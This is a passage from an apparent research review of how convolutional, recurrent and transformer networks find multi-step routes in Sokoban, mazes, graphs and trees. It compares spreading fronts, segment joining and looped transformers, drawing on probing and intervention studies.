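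Theory gives a clearer idea of what weight sharing alone might do. In *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, Mori and Weber (2026) compared two networks that look at the same small windows. One uses the same kernel at all P positions of the input, and the other learns a separate kernel for each position. Both are trained to imitate a third network that uses a shared kernel. When the inputs at different positions are uncorrelated, both networks follow the same path through training, but the one without sharing takes exactly P times as many steps because each of its kernels learns only from its own position.

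When the inputs are correlated, the advantage of sharing shrinks. If each network uses its best learning rate, the network without sharing can even have lower error early in training. Mori and Weber give both networks a single layer of kernels and random inputs, so the result doesn't transfer directly to Sokoban, where walls form connected structures and the network runs many layers in series.

An experiment on a different task also suggests that weight sharing helps. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) removed it from convolutional networks that learn an artificial language with several levels of structure. The resulting local networks learned the two lowest levels about as quickly as the convolutional ones but took noticeably longer to learn the higher levels. However, *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks*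 showed that weight sharing doesn't help on every task.

We can predict part of the missing experiment's result fairly confidently. If a recurrent network with unshared 3×3 kernels learned Sokoban, any activity that crossed the board through its kernels would still move in short steps, because the speed limit doesn't depend on weight sharing. The network would probably need far more training, and paths might grow well in some parts of the board and badly in others.

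### Puzzles where distant squares matter

In Sokoban and in mazes, a route is a chain of neighbouring squares. Almost any method that builds a route piece by piece will appear to spread across the board, even a textbook search program with no neural network. The puzzle itself could therefore cause some of the spreading. To test this, we would want to keep the network and change the puzzle so that the important connections are not between neighbours.

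Boxworld comes close. The agent moves around a 14×14 grid that contains coloured keys, most of them locked inside boxes. A key opens only a box whose lock has the same colour, and opening it gives the agent the next key. Each key works once, so opening the wrong box can make the level unsolvable. The agent mainly has to plan the order in which to open the boxes. A key may lie far from the lock it matches, and the squares between them matter mostly as ground to walk over.

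Guez and colleagues report that after 200 million steps, DRC solved about 80% of Boxworld levels and their best ResNet about 50%. A relational model, which uses attention to compare distant parts of the grid, solved less than 10%, although it seems better suited to matching keys with locks. Several methods, including the relational model, eventually learned the game well, so the difference is mostly in how quickly they learn. The ResNet had 3.8 million weights and DRC had 3.6 million, which makes this comparison fairer than the one in Sokoban.

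DRC can therefore learn quickly even when the plan isn't a chain of neighbouring squares. This weakens the simplest version of the architectural argument, in which the network does well because its kernel matches the puzzle's rules. Some matching may still matter, since the agent has to walk from square to square. DRC can also broadcast a summary of the board, and a maximum over all squares can indicate, for example, that there is a red lock somewhere.

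Guez and colleagues measured only scores in Boxworld, so we don't know whether a plan spreads there. If probes showed the network linking a key directly to a distant lock, the plan's square-by-square growth in Sokoban would look more like a response to that puzzle. If the link spread across the empty squares in between, the convolutional kernels would be the more likely cause.

In Mini PacMan, a small version of the arcade game, the agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it, and certain pills let it eat the ghosts for a short time. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) on 13×13 Mini PacMan mazes with the same training method as in Sokoban. They probed the network for the direction from which the agent would next enter each square, and found little evidence that the network represented it.

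Limiting the prediction to the next 16 moves worked better. A single-square probe could then predict which squares the agent would visit. A probe that read a 3×3 patch was much better at also predicting the agent's direction, so the network may spread that information over several squares or may not represent it at all. The decoded plans still formed connected paths that developed gradually, but they often led to a nearby pill or an edible ghost, and the agent rewrote large parts of them as it went.

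The shorter horizon makes sense because long plans are of little use when ghosts keep changing the situation. The architecture and training method were essentially the same as in Sokoban, but the plans differed in length, stability and perhaps in how the network stored them. This is good evidence that the game affects the plan. Connected paths appeared in both games, but both also have local movement on a grid, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the kernels or the rules produce them. Bush and colleagues describe these results as very preliminary.

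Outside grid puzzles, the benefit of a convolutional memory is less consistent. Guez and colleagues trained DRC(3,3) and flat LSTMs on five Atari games without further tuning. DRC did much better on two and about the same on the other three. The LSTMs received the encoded picture uncompressed, whereas in Sokoban they were handicapped by compression. The games differ from Sokoban in too many ways to isolate the effect of local rules, but the results suggest that DRC's large advantage in Sokoban depends partly on the puzzle.

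### Spreading without planning

We can also keep the local kernels but switch to a task that has no agent, route or goal, and so needs no planning. Jacobs, Budzinski and colleagues (2025), in *Traveling Waves Integrate Spatial Information Through Time*, trained recurrent convolutional networks to label every pixel of an image with the object it belongs to. In one set of images, the network must label each pixel inside a polygon with the polygon's number of sides. A small kernel centered on a pixel in the middle doesn't cover the corners, so information has to reach that pixel from the edge.

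The networks learned to send waves of activity across the shapes. Some were strongly biased toward waves, because their designers built them from coupled oscillators and set the starting kernel to one that produces waves. Others used ConvLSTMs, the same kind of unit as in DRC, with no special starting weights, and they also learned to produce waves. Few images distinguish the two cases, but they show activity spreading in an architecture close to DRC's on a task that requires no planning.

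The insideness networks of Villalobos and colleagues also spread activity across a picture, but they do no planning. The probes and edits in Sokoban are much stronger evidence of planning than spreading activity alone, because they test what the activity represents and whether it affects the agent's choices.

Unlike the plans in Sokoban, the waves carried much of their useful information in their rhythm. Jacobs and colleagues tried several methods of reading the label from the network. In images of Tetris-like blocks, a ConvLSTM labelled 97% of the object pixels correctly when the readout used the whole history of each pixel's activity, but only 59% when it used the final state. DT-Net and DRC have to hold an answer or a plan in their current state, which may be why their activity tends to leave a marked path behind it.

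Jacobs and colleagues conclude that waves are an optimal solution when a network can pass information only locally, but their experiments don't show this, because they compare only a few kinds of network and don't rule out other local methods. Waves do seem easy to learn. The oscillator network labelled 99% of the object pixels in the block images on average, with almost no variation between runs, whereas ordinary convolutional networks with 16 or 32 layers often failed to train.

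In one demonstration, they did no training at all. They set the weights of a small recurrent network by hand so that it would simulate a vibrating square drum, with the kernel

```
0   1   0
1  −4   1
0   1   0
```

which has the same cross of ones around its centre as the flood-fill kernel. A single disturbance in the middle travelled outwards and reflected from the edges, and the network vibrated at almost exactly the frequencies that physics predicts for a drum of that size. Repeated local updates can thus produce organised spreading that depends on the shape of the whole board, with no learning and no plan. But someone chose these weights carefully, so the demonstration does not tell us what random weights would do.

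### Two missing controls

Two further controls would help separate the effects of architecture, puzzle and training: running the same analysis on an untrained network, and training a network on boards whose squares are in a scrambled order. None of the experiments described above includes either control, though such controls may exist for other networks.

Bush and colleagues did use other controls. They trained probes on the raw board to check whether the probes were working out the plan themselves, and they edited the network with random vectors to check whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect. Both controls are useful, but neither shows how much of the pattern would appear in an untrained DRC.

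A probe's accuracy could rise somewhat over the first few updates of an untrained DRC, even if the network contained no plan. Random kernels still mix each square's values with those of its neighbours, so with more updates, each square's values depend on a larger patch of the board. In the raw-board probes, a larger patch made the agent's future moves easier to predict.

This can't easily account for the main result in Sokoban, where the plans kept improving over 15 ticks although information can cross the board in three. It also can't account for the successful edits. But it could inflate the apparent growth during the first move, and many of the pictures of spreading plans come from that move. Training the same probes on several untrained networks would measure the effect.

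To scramble the boards, we would choose one random rearrangement of the squares and apply it to every level, in training and in testing. The puzzle would stay as hard in principle, because each square would have the same neighbours under the rules, even though they would no longer be next to each other in the picture. A fully dense network would be unaffected, since its first layer treats all positions alike, but a 3×3 kernel would no longer cover the squares involved in a push.

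If a DRC failed to learn the scrambled puzzle, this would show how much it relies on its kernel matching the rules. If it learned, probes could show whether the plan still grew one move at a time along the route. The next square of the route would often be on the far side of the picture, so the kernels would no longer favour growth in that order, and it would have to come from the puzzle or the training.

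## How do transformers that run only once find multi-step routes?

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, can connect distant squares as easily as adjacent ones, so their architecture has no built-in match with the rules of a grid puzzle. Researchers have trained small transformers to find routes through trees, graphs and mazes. If routes grow in short steps in convolutional networks because the kernels are small, there is no particular reason to expect the same in a transformer.

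### Attention instead of kernels

A transformer receives its input as a list of *tokens*, such as words or the coordinates of squares. It keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and updates all the vectors in every layer. Where a convolutional network applies a kernel, a transformer uses *attention*. It multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then compares token i's query with every token j's key and turns the results into weights w(i, j), which are largest where the two match best. Token i receives

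Σⱼ w(i, j) · value(j).

If one key matches far better than the rest, token i in effect copies that key's value, however far apart the two tokens are in the list. Each such set of three matrices is an attention *head*, and a layer can have several. A small dense network then processes each token separately.

Training a kernel fixes one weight for each neighbouring square. Training a head fixes only the rule for computing the weights, so the tokens that exchange information can change with every input. Any token can read from any other in a single layer. (Many language models let tokens read only from earlier ones, but at any distance.)

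A transformer applies the same weights at every token, much as a convolutional network applies the same kernel at every square. But each transformer layer can combine information from distant tokens, not just nearby ones, and has its own weights. A transformer normally runs through its layers once for each token of its answer, although transformers that loop over their layers or write out their reasoning can take many more steps.

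*Symmetry-Aware Transformer Training for Automated Planning* (Fritzsche, Gestrin and Seipp, 2026) describes a drawback of this freedom. Graph networks have connections between neighbours built in, but a transformer has to learn from data which tokens belong together and which differences to ignore, such as the names of objects. With eight objects and eight arbitrary names, there are 40,320 ways to label the same planning problem. An earlier transformer with 117 million weights did poorly on problems harder than those it was trained on. When Fritzsche and colleagues trained much smaller transformers to process relabelled copies of a problem alike, performance improved in three of four kinds of planning problem.

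### Learning which squares are neighbours

In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on mazes written as text. Each maze was a list of connections between neighbouring squares, in random order, followed by the start, the target and the route. Every square had its own token, and nothing in the tokens showed which squares were side by side. After training, nearby squares tended to have similar vectors, so the network had learned some of the grid's geometry from the mazes alone.

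The walls differ from maze to maze, so the network has to get them from the list of connections. Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, identified heads that seem to do this. Each connection takes up four tokens: a square, a linking symbol, another square and a separator. In both networks they studied, first-layer heads read the squares one and three tokens before the separator and combined them at the separator, where later layers can find the whole connection.

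In the 2023 study, probes could reconstruct an entire maze from a single token's vector in an early layer. Copying the whole layout to one square seemed to require a lot of computation in a convolutional network, but attention can do it with little, at least for small mazes.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues also found what they call an *adjacency head*, which reads mostly from squares one step along a corridor from the current square. It therefore acts somewhat like a kernel that respects walls. However, the network writes the route one square at a time, and the head operates at the end of the route written so far. This is more like checking which neighboring squares are open at each step than like a front that has already explored the maze. The researchers did not test whether the network needs this head.

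Their larger network also had trouble with walls. On 6×6 mazes without loops, it reached the target 99.2% of the time, but only 84.0% of its routes stayed out of walls. A transformer has to learn that movement is local, and this one had only partly learned it.

### Sixteen links in four rounds

Suppose a path has 17 points, numbered 0 to 16, with a link from each point to the next. A front that starts at 0 and moves one link per update needs 16 updates to reach the end.

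A faster method gives every point a record of the farthest point it knows it can reach. At first, this is just the next point. In each round, every point looks up the record of the point it has recorded and adopts it:

new end(v) = end(end(v)).

The record at point 0 then changes as follows:

```
start     0 → 1
round 1   0 → 2     (reads from point 1)
round 2   0 → 4     (reads from point 2)
round 3   0 → 8     (reads from point 4)
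round 4   0 → 16    (reads from point 8)
```

All the other points extend their records at the same time, so point 8 already has a segment of eight links when point 0 uses it. A path of n links takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up, which is ten rounds for a thousand links.

The method depends on reading directly from distant positions. In a straight corridor with 3×3 kernels, information would need 1, 2, 4 and then 8 updates to travel the distances in the four rounds. The total of 15 updates is about as many as a spreading front would need. With attention, each round can fit in one layer.

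Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) developed the theory behind this in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*. They proved that transformers and a standard model of parallel computing, in which many machines with small memories exchange messages in rounds, can simulate each other, with the number of layers roughly proportional to the number of rounds. A transformer can therefore identify the connected parts of a graph with a number of layers that grows as log D, where D is the length of the shortest route between the two nodes that are farthest apart within any part.

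They also argue that much shallower transformers can't do it, but this argument relies on a conjecture about how many rounds parallel machines need to tell one large cycle from two smaller ones. *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (2024) extends both results to a wider class of graph problems. Its lower limit on depth assumes that the vectors are short compared with the input and that the network doesn't receive an enormous number of blank tokens as extra workspace.

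Sanford and colleagues also tested whether training finds such solutions. In their task, the network looks at a letter in a string, finds its previous occurrence and moves to the letter that followed it there. It repeats this k times. They proved that log₂ k + 2 layers are enough, with the logarithm rounded down, which gives six layers for 16 hops. They trained transformers with two to six layers on strings of 100 letters. Transformers with four layers handled about four hops, those with five layers about eight, and those with six layers all 16 that they tested. The attention patterns closely matched the intermediate results of the construction in the proof.

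In the same paper, the transformer loses this advantage if each token can read only from a window of nearby tokens and some evenly spaced others. It then needs at least k layers for k hops, unless the window or some other dimension of the network is large. Graph networks that pass messages only along links also need far more layers than transformers to test whether a graph is connected. These proofs are about worst cases, but they come close to the comparison we want because they compare networks that differ in locality on the same task.

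### What depth allows and what training finds

The later paper *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives exact distances for a simplified transformer. Each vertex (a point in the graph) starts with a list of its direct neighbours. Attention lets vertex u find a vertex w whose list overlaps with its own. Vertex w can be two links away, and its list extends one link further, so copying that list triples u's range from one link to three. The next layer triples it again to nine. With L layers the range is 3^L, which the paper proves is the maximum when no weight is negative. In the experiments, two-layer networks were reliable only for points up to 9 links apart, and three-layer networks only up to 27.

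*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves a related result for transformers that write out a depth-first search. Two layers are enough to choose each next step of the search. With L ≥ 3 layers, the transformer can also check whether the target lies within 1 + 2^(L−3) links before it follows a branch.

| Method | Distance covered | Layers or updates for 16 links |
|---|---|---|
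| Front that moves one link at a time | One more link per update | 16 |
| Joining segments, in the abstract | Doubles each round | 4 |
| Following letters in a string | Roughly doubles with each layer | 6 |
| Look-ahead during a depth-first search | 1 + 2^(L−3) | 7 |
| Connectivity in the simplified transformer | 3^L | 3 |

The table shows what transformers could do with suitable weights, but Ye and colleagues found that training often doesn't produce such weights. They trained an ordinary two-layer transformer on random graphs with 20 vertices, and it was almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind. On graphs made of two separate chains of ten vertices, it got almost none exactly right, although no two connected vertices were more than nine links apart. It had learned to guess that two vertices are connected if both have many links.

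They attribute this to too many training graphs having connections longer than nine links, which two layers can't trace. On those graphs only the shortcut reduces the loss, so training strengthens it. When they removed those graphs, the same network learned a method that worked on the chains. The architecture's range therefore affects which problems the network can solve and which method it learns for the problems within that range.

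### Climbing a tree one link per layer

Trained transformers don't always use doubling. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a six-layer transformer with one head per layer on binary trees with 16 nodes. The network received the links in shuffled order, the root, and a goal at the end of a branch. It had to write the path from the root to the goal. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of unseen trees.

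The first layer combines the two ends of each link at one token, much as in the maze transformers. The next five layers can then each look up the parent of the last node reached, starting from the goal. Brinkmann and colleagues call this *backward chaining*. They tested it by replacing a head's output with its output from a different tree that had the same node at that point in the chain. On paths of up to five links, the network kept nearly all its performance after the replacement.

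This looks a lot like a front, since the known part of the path grows by one link per layer. But the path accumulates in the vector of a single token instead of spreading over a map. The process also involves no choice between branches, because every node in a tree has only one parent.

For paths of more than five links, the network also runs the same climb from other nodes in parallel. It stores the resulting pieces of path at tokens it no longer needs and joins them to the piece that starts at the goal. When the researchers replaced the contents of these tokens with values from another tree, short paths were unaffected, but predictions on longer ones got markedly worse. The network therefore combines a front-like method with segment joining. As a fallback, it favours children of the current node that have children of their own.

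### Merging reachable sets

In a general graph, a node can have several parents, so climbing from the goal no longer gives a single path. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained six-layer transformers on graphs with one-way links and no cycles. Given a start and a goal, the network had to name the next node on a path between them. The researchers controlled the *lookahead*, roughly the number of steps the network must search before it can tell the right branch from the wrong ones.

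The choice of training graphs mattered here too. A network trained on ordinary random graphs did badly when the lookahead was large, because large lookaheads are very rare in such graphs. A network trained equally often on every lookahead up to 20 was nearly perfect on all the kinds of graph tested.

To learn how a trained transformer finds routes, researchers changed individual attention weights and input tokens and traced which changes affected the answer. They concluded that each vertex's token stores a set of vertices reachable from that vertex. In each layer, the token can add the set stored for a vertex at the edge of its current set, so its set can double in size. The researchers did not find this method when they repeated the analysis on an untrained transformer, a control that the Sokoban experiments lacked.

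A vertex's set grows from layer to layer by absorbing whole segments that other tokens have already built, although a plot of the growing region could be mistaken for a front. Many of the merges were smaller than they could have been, which Saparov and colleagues attribute to the network having more layers than its task required. This may explain why a network trained on lookaheads up to 12 could handle 13 and 14 but nothing longer.

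With eight layers, the proportion of training runs that succeeded fell towards zero as the graphs grew, although eight layers could cover 256 links if each doubled the distance. Larger networks did not consistently need less training to find the solution. These were small models from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about the limits of current ones, but it shows that a network can have enough layers to use a fast method and still have difficulty learning it.

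### Chains of facts and chess moves

To join segments of a route, a transformer must store them somewhere. When the graph is given as text, each vertex has its own tokens, where segments can be stored. A network that has memorised the links in its weights may have nowhere to store them.

*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) trained GPT-2-style transformers on invented facts, such as who instructs whom, and asked questions that required chaining two to four of them. The network had to answer immediately. The researchers then replaced the internal values in one layer with those from a question with a different intermediate person. These replacements showed that the first person in the chain mattered most in the first layer, the second in the second and third layers, and later people in later layers. The network therefore follows the chain roughly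 in order from layer to layer, which resembles a spreading front, although there is no map for it to spread across.

They also proved that, in the worst case, the number of layers must grow in proportion to the number of hops if the size of each layer stays fixed. The proof assumes that the attention weights do not depend on the person in the question. In their larger dataset, learning two hops took about 20,000 training questions, three hops took ten times that number, and four hops took a hundred times that number. Teaching the shorter chains first reduced the four-hop requirement to five times the two-hop number.

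In 2024, Erik Jenner and co-authors studied the transformer in the chess program Leela Chess Zero, which has one token for each square of the board. They found that its choice of move depended on information stored at the squares of future moves, and that some attention heads carried information between those squares. In positions with a single best line of play, a probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Saparov and colleagues cite this work among the evidence for shallow search in a single run. This search doesn't look much like a front, since the important links connect one move to another, and consecutive chess moves often involve squares that are far apart.

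### Language models and grid mazes

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, tested four language models on grid mazes from 5×5 to 9×9 cells, with 50 mazes of each size. The models were Gemini-2.5-Flash, GPT-5-mini, Claude-Haiku-4.5 and DeepSeek-Chat. When the prompt gave the maze as a list of connections and asked only for the route, accuracy on 5×5 mazes ranged from 0% for Claude-Haiku-4.5 to 32% for GPT-5-mini. On 9×9 mazes, no model did better than 10%. The models often headed straight for the target and ignored the walls. (Asking for written reasoning first raised the 5×5 scores of the other three models to between 74% and 86%, but did not help GPT-5-mini.)

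These scores are weak evidence about what happens inside a single run, because some of the models can reason before showing an answer, even when the prompt doesn't ask them to, and the study didn't examine their internal values. All four models date from 2025, and three are their makers' smaller models. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the low scores don't establish a limit on transformers or on current language models.

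In a side experiment, Li, Zhu and colleagues trained T5, an older language model, on 8,000 mazes of a single size. After training on 5×5 mazes, it solved 80.6% of new 5×5 mazes but only 9.3% of 9×9 ones. DT-Net, which trained on mazes of about the same size, also worked on much larger ones. The comparison is rough because the data and input formats differ. On larger mazes, T5 has to handle coordinates that never appeared in its training mazes, while DT-Net's shared kernel uses no coordinates.

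### The cost of separate layers

A transformer that runs once needs a separate copy of a step in every layer that performs it, whereas a recurrent network can repeat the step with the same weights. Each layer of Brinkmann and colleagues' network has about 197,000 weights, about 66,000 of them in the attention head. Extending the climb by one link takes another head, and in practice another layer.

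This is a reason to doubt that language models contain long iterative procedures. A network that performs the step in only a few layers can't solve the longest problems, but performing it in most layers uses a large share of the weights for one task and leaves fewer for everything else the model has to learn. Training on varied text should therefore favour shallow procedures or shortcuts.

The objection seems right that following a route step by step uses up layers, but it probably overstates how much those steps compete with other computation. A layer can have many heads, so a step need not occupy the whole layer. Layers can also do different work on different inputs. In the tree network, the last two layers climb the tree when the path is short and do something else when it is long. Joining segments also reduces the number of layers needed, since sixteen links take four rounds of joining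 instead of sixteen separate steps.

Chaining facts stored in the weights may require more capacity, because the network may have to store a fact in several layers if it can be needed at any point in a chain. The experiment by Yao and colleagues avoids this problem because its people belong to five levels and each fact leads from one level to the next. The first hop always uses facts about the lowest level, the second uses facts about the level above, and so on.

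None of these experiments measures the competition directly, because each small network learned essentially one kind of task. A better test would train a transformer on a mixture of path-finding and ordinary text and gradually increase the share of text. If the longest solvable path became shorter one link at a time, the network would be using fewer layers for path-finding. If accuracy fell on paths of all lengths, the tasks would more likely be interfering with each other within the same layers.

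### How much of the explanation transfers

Transformers that run only once mostly do not find routes by taking short steps across a board, which is expected if small kernels cause those steps. The transformers that learned to merge reachable sets or follow letters through a string could read from any position in their input, and they learned to join distant pieces. This supports the architectural explanation of spreading in convolutional networks, but only indirectly, because the transformers solved different tasks and received lists instead of pictures.

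The tree, graph and fact-chaining networks built up partial solutions from layer to layer, as the convolutional ResNet refined its Sokoban plans from block to block. In the tree and fact-chaining networks, which have no local kernel, solutions grew by one link per layer because the networks looked up each link only after finding the previous one. A small kernel is therefore not the only possible cause of front-like growth.

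## Does running the same transformer block repeatedly bring the spreading back?

A *looped transformer* applies the same block of layers several times before it gives an answer. It is recurrent, like DT-Net and DRC, but it uses attention instead of a small convolutional kernel, so any square can read from any other in a single layer. Looped transformers trained on mazes should also develop a spreading front if recurrence alone causes it, but not if spreading needs the small kernel.

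The test is imperfect. A front could come from the puzzle rather than the looping, because attention can learn to read mainly from neighbouring squares when that helps. Researchers who look at the network only between loops could also miss a front, because each loop contains several layers and the front could cross much of the board within a single loop.

### Two small networks on large mazes

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced HRM, a looped transformer with 27 million weights. HRM keeps two states, each with one vector per square. A four-layer module updates the *fast* state twice, taking the maze as input each time, and then a second four-layer module updates the *slow* state once. One *segment* runs this cycle twice, for 24 layers in all, and then computes an answer from the slow state. The network runs up to 16 segments, each continuing from the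 final states of the one before. Training scores the answer after every segment.

Their maze task, Maze-Hard, uses 30×30 grids whose shortest routes are longer than 110 steps. It has 1,000 training mazes and 1,000 test mazes, and only a shortest route counts as correct. The network receives each grid as a list of 900 tokens, row by row. Neighbours within a row are adjacent in the list, but the square below is 30 places later, so the format gives the network little bias towards short steps on the board.

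*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplified the design into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a single two-layer network that updates a working state several times, then updates the current answer, and repeats. One version uses attention and the other uses a *dense mixing layer*, which has a separate weight for every pair of board positions. The table shows the percentage of test puzzles each network solved. Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles, also has 1,000 training examples.

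| Network | Weights (millions) | Maze-Hard | Sudoku-Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-layer transformer, run once | 27 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| HRM | 27 | 74.5 | 55.0 |
| TRM with attention | 7 | 85.3 | 74.7 |
| TRM with dense mixing | 19 (mazes), 5 (Sudoku) | 0.0 | 87.4 |

The single-pass transformer had the same size and training setup as HRM but learned neither task. Repetition therefore made a large difference with so few examples, although it also gave HRM far more computation, up to 384 layers in a full run. The division into fast and slow states seems less important. Rodrigues and Kang (2026) found in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* that looped transformers with a single state did about as well as HRM on Sudoku. A looped model in *Solve the Loop* (2026) has since raised accuracy on the mazes to 93.1%.

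### Why dense mixing fails on mazes

One matrix that connects every position in a 30×30 maze to every other has 900 × 900 = 810,000 weights, compared with 6,561 for a Sudoku grid. The positions don't share these weights. This matters less in Sudoku, where the same squares constrain one another in every puzzle, than in a maze, where the walls determine which squares are connected.

Jolicoeur-Martineau suggests that the dense version of TRM failed on mazes because of its inductive bias and because it had too many weights for such a large grid. This failure is consistent with other evidence that sharing weights over positions helps, such as the flat LSTM's poor score in Sokoban. Both versions of TRM loop, so recurrence alone is not enough to solve the mazes.

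However, the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from sharing, because attention also computes new connections for each maze, while the dense layer always uses the same ones. Fixed connections alone can't explain the dense version's failure, since convolutional kernels don't change between mazes either, and DT-Net solves mazes well. But they could contribute, and the dense version might succeed if trained on more than 1,000 mazes. The comparison also doesn't test locality, because both versions connect every square to every other.

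### What the intermediate answers look like

Wang and colleagues decoded an answer from HRM's states at each internal step. In their maze example, the network first seemed to mark several possible paths at once, then removed blocked or inefficient ones, and finally refined the remaining outline. They say this does not establish which algorithm the network uses. The early stage resembles what Earle and colleagues' maze networks learned. The removal could be dead-end filling, but Wang and colleagues don't say where it started.

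Rodrigues and Kang found that HRM's maze solutions largely settle after the first recurrent update. This makes the slowest kind of front, which advances one square per layer from each end, unlikely. It could cover at most 48 squares in the 24 layers of a segment, and the routes are more than 110 steps long. Joining pieces of the route that double in length each round remains possible, since it would take only about seven rounds. Dead-end filling also remains possible if the side branches are short enough.

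They then replaced HRM's fast state with one from a different maze. Doing this at the fourth step or later cut the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points. DT-Net recovered when Bansal and colleagues swapped its state in a similar way, so HRM seems to rely more than DT-Net on a route it has already stored. Probes could also read properties of the route from HRM's states, but removing the directions the probes used had no more effect than removing random ones. These probe results are therefore weaker evidence about HRM's method than the readable plans in Sokoban, where editing the plan changed the agent's moves.

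Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, measured how far information travels in TRM and HRM. They added noise to the values of one square on the route and recorded how much of the resulting change fell on that square or its neighbors along the route. An even spread would put about 2.6% of the change there. Within a single phase of the computation, 58% of the change in the state that holds the answer fell there in TRM, and 37% in HRM. They conclude that the networks write information locally and that repeated updates build these local pieces into a larger solution.

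The 58% isn't clear evidence of local propagation, because the measure includes the disturbed square itself. A transformer layer adds its result to what a token already holds, so some of the 58% may be noise that never moved. By the next cycle, only 3.9% of the change in TRM was on or next to the original square, barely more than an even spread would give. TRM passes through about ten layers in a cycle, so a rule that moved the change one square per layer would have kept it within about ten squares in each direction. The disturbance seems to travel much farther than that.

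Miyanishi and Morimura also found that answers decoded after the first step already contain much of the final route. But neither analysis follows the route layer by layer inside that first step, where most of it forms.

In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) found that HRM's error on Sudoku falls smoothly from segment to segment when averaged over many puzzles. In individual puzzles, the error usually drops quickly at first, stays level for many segments, and then either falls suddenly to zero or never reaches it. They describe this as guessing. Rodrigues and Kang describe the same model as refining its answer step by step, but their accuracy curves are averages, so both sets of measurements can be right. Averages on mazes could hide sudden changes in the same way.

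Hints from other maze models are mixed. *Continuous Memory Machines* (2026) presents a recurrent model that attends to images of 39×39 mazes and predicts the whole list of moves at each of 50 internal steps. It solved 61.6% of the mazes, and in the published example its attention moves along a path through the maze without a small kernel. But the attention follows one path instead of exploring every branch as a flood would, and training on an ordered list of moves may encourage this scan.

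*TACIT* (2026) describes a transformer whose routes seem to appear along their whole length at once, but its pictures compare different stages of training, not successive steps on one maze.

These analyses don't settle what looped transformers do on mazes. HRM and TRM seem more likely to form most of the route early and then revise it than to build it through a slowly spreading front.

### Fronts with an adjustable speed

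The clearest example of a spreading front in a looped transformer comes from a task without a board. In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026), the network receives a list of rearrangements of four or five objects and must give their combined effect up to each position. This is like computing running totals, except that the order of the items matters. In every model that learned the task, correct answers advanced along the list from loop to loop. Attention also makes a faster method possible, in which segments of the list are joined, but the models did not use it.

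The number of loops allowed in training determined the speed of this front. It moved exactly one item per loop when training allowed one loop per item. When training allowed fewer loops, it moved faster, in each case at the minimum speed needed to finish. When the loops ran out too early, the network failed on the last positions. Running it for about twice as many loops as in training raised accuracy there from near zero to near perfect, although some models got worse again with even more loops.

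The size of a convolutional kernel, fixed before training, limits how far information can move in one step. A looped transformer can learn how far to move it in each loop, and that distance can vary between inputs. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) trained looped transformers on graphs in which each node leads to exactly one other. The network was given a starting node and had to name the node eight links away, and training scored only this final answer. When the researchers read out an answer after every loop, the eight-loop model advanced mostly one node per loop on one walk and mostly two on another. A six-loop model advanced irregularly.

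To find out what determines how many nodes the network advances per loop, they froze a trained network and inserted a small linear map before one extra loop. One version of the map made the frozen block advance one node with 99.6% accuracy, and another made it advance two with 98.2%. The map acts on each token separately, so it can't follow links by itself. When they copied attention weights from a two-node run into a one-node run, the share of two-node answers rose from 0.1% to 65.9%. The number of nodes advanced therefore depends largely on the attention weights, which the network recomputes in every loop.

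Supervision also changed the pace. Wu and colleagues trained five pairs of networks, scoring one network in each pair only on the final node and the other on the correct node after every loop. They then tried to steer both kinds with the linear maps. The networks scored after every loop could always advance one node, but advanced two only 13.2% of the time. Those scored only on the final node advanced one node 66.5% of the time and two nodes 50.5% of the time. Training could impose a fixed one-node step, but sharing weights between loops did not guarantee it.

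In both tasks, each answer follows from the one before, with no branches to choose between. They show that recurrence can produce a front without a small kernel, but not that a looped transformer would explore a maze this way.

### Searching in writing

A language model that writes out its reasoning is recurrent in a second sense, because it reads what it has already written before adding each token. The text serves as its memory. Researchers can teach a transformer to write out a search by training it on *traces*, records of the steps an ordinary search program takes.

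In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with about 380 million weights on traces of A* solving 500,000 mazes of 30×30 squares. A* is a search algorithm that always continues from the square with the lowest total of distance travelled so far and estimated distance to the goal. Each line of a trace records a square that A* has discovered or finished with, along with these two distances. The transformer found a correct route in 80% of new mazes made by the same generator.

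On 100 grids without walls, the network found a valid route in only five. On some of the others, it kept writing until it reached the 32,000-token limit. Its traces matched real A* traces fairly well in length on familiar mazes, but not on some other types. The network had learned to produce something like A* on one kind of maze. Convolutional networks taught search steps also failed on mazes with a different topology, so this problem isn't specific to either architecture.

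The order in which such a network explores comes from its traces. In *Library of Layers (LoL)* (Rahmani, McLeish and colleagues, 2026), one transformer learned five maze strategies that shared a written format and differed only in the order they visited squares. Its *router*, a small component that picks which layer to run next, learned a different order of layers for each strategy. When Rahmani and colleagues forced one strategy's layer order, the network followed that strategy close to 100% of the time. The same weights could therefore produce several orders of exploration, so seeing one of them wouldn't show that the architecture favours it or that training discovered it.

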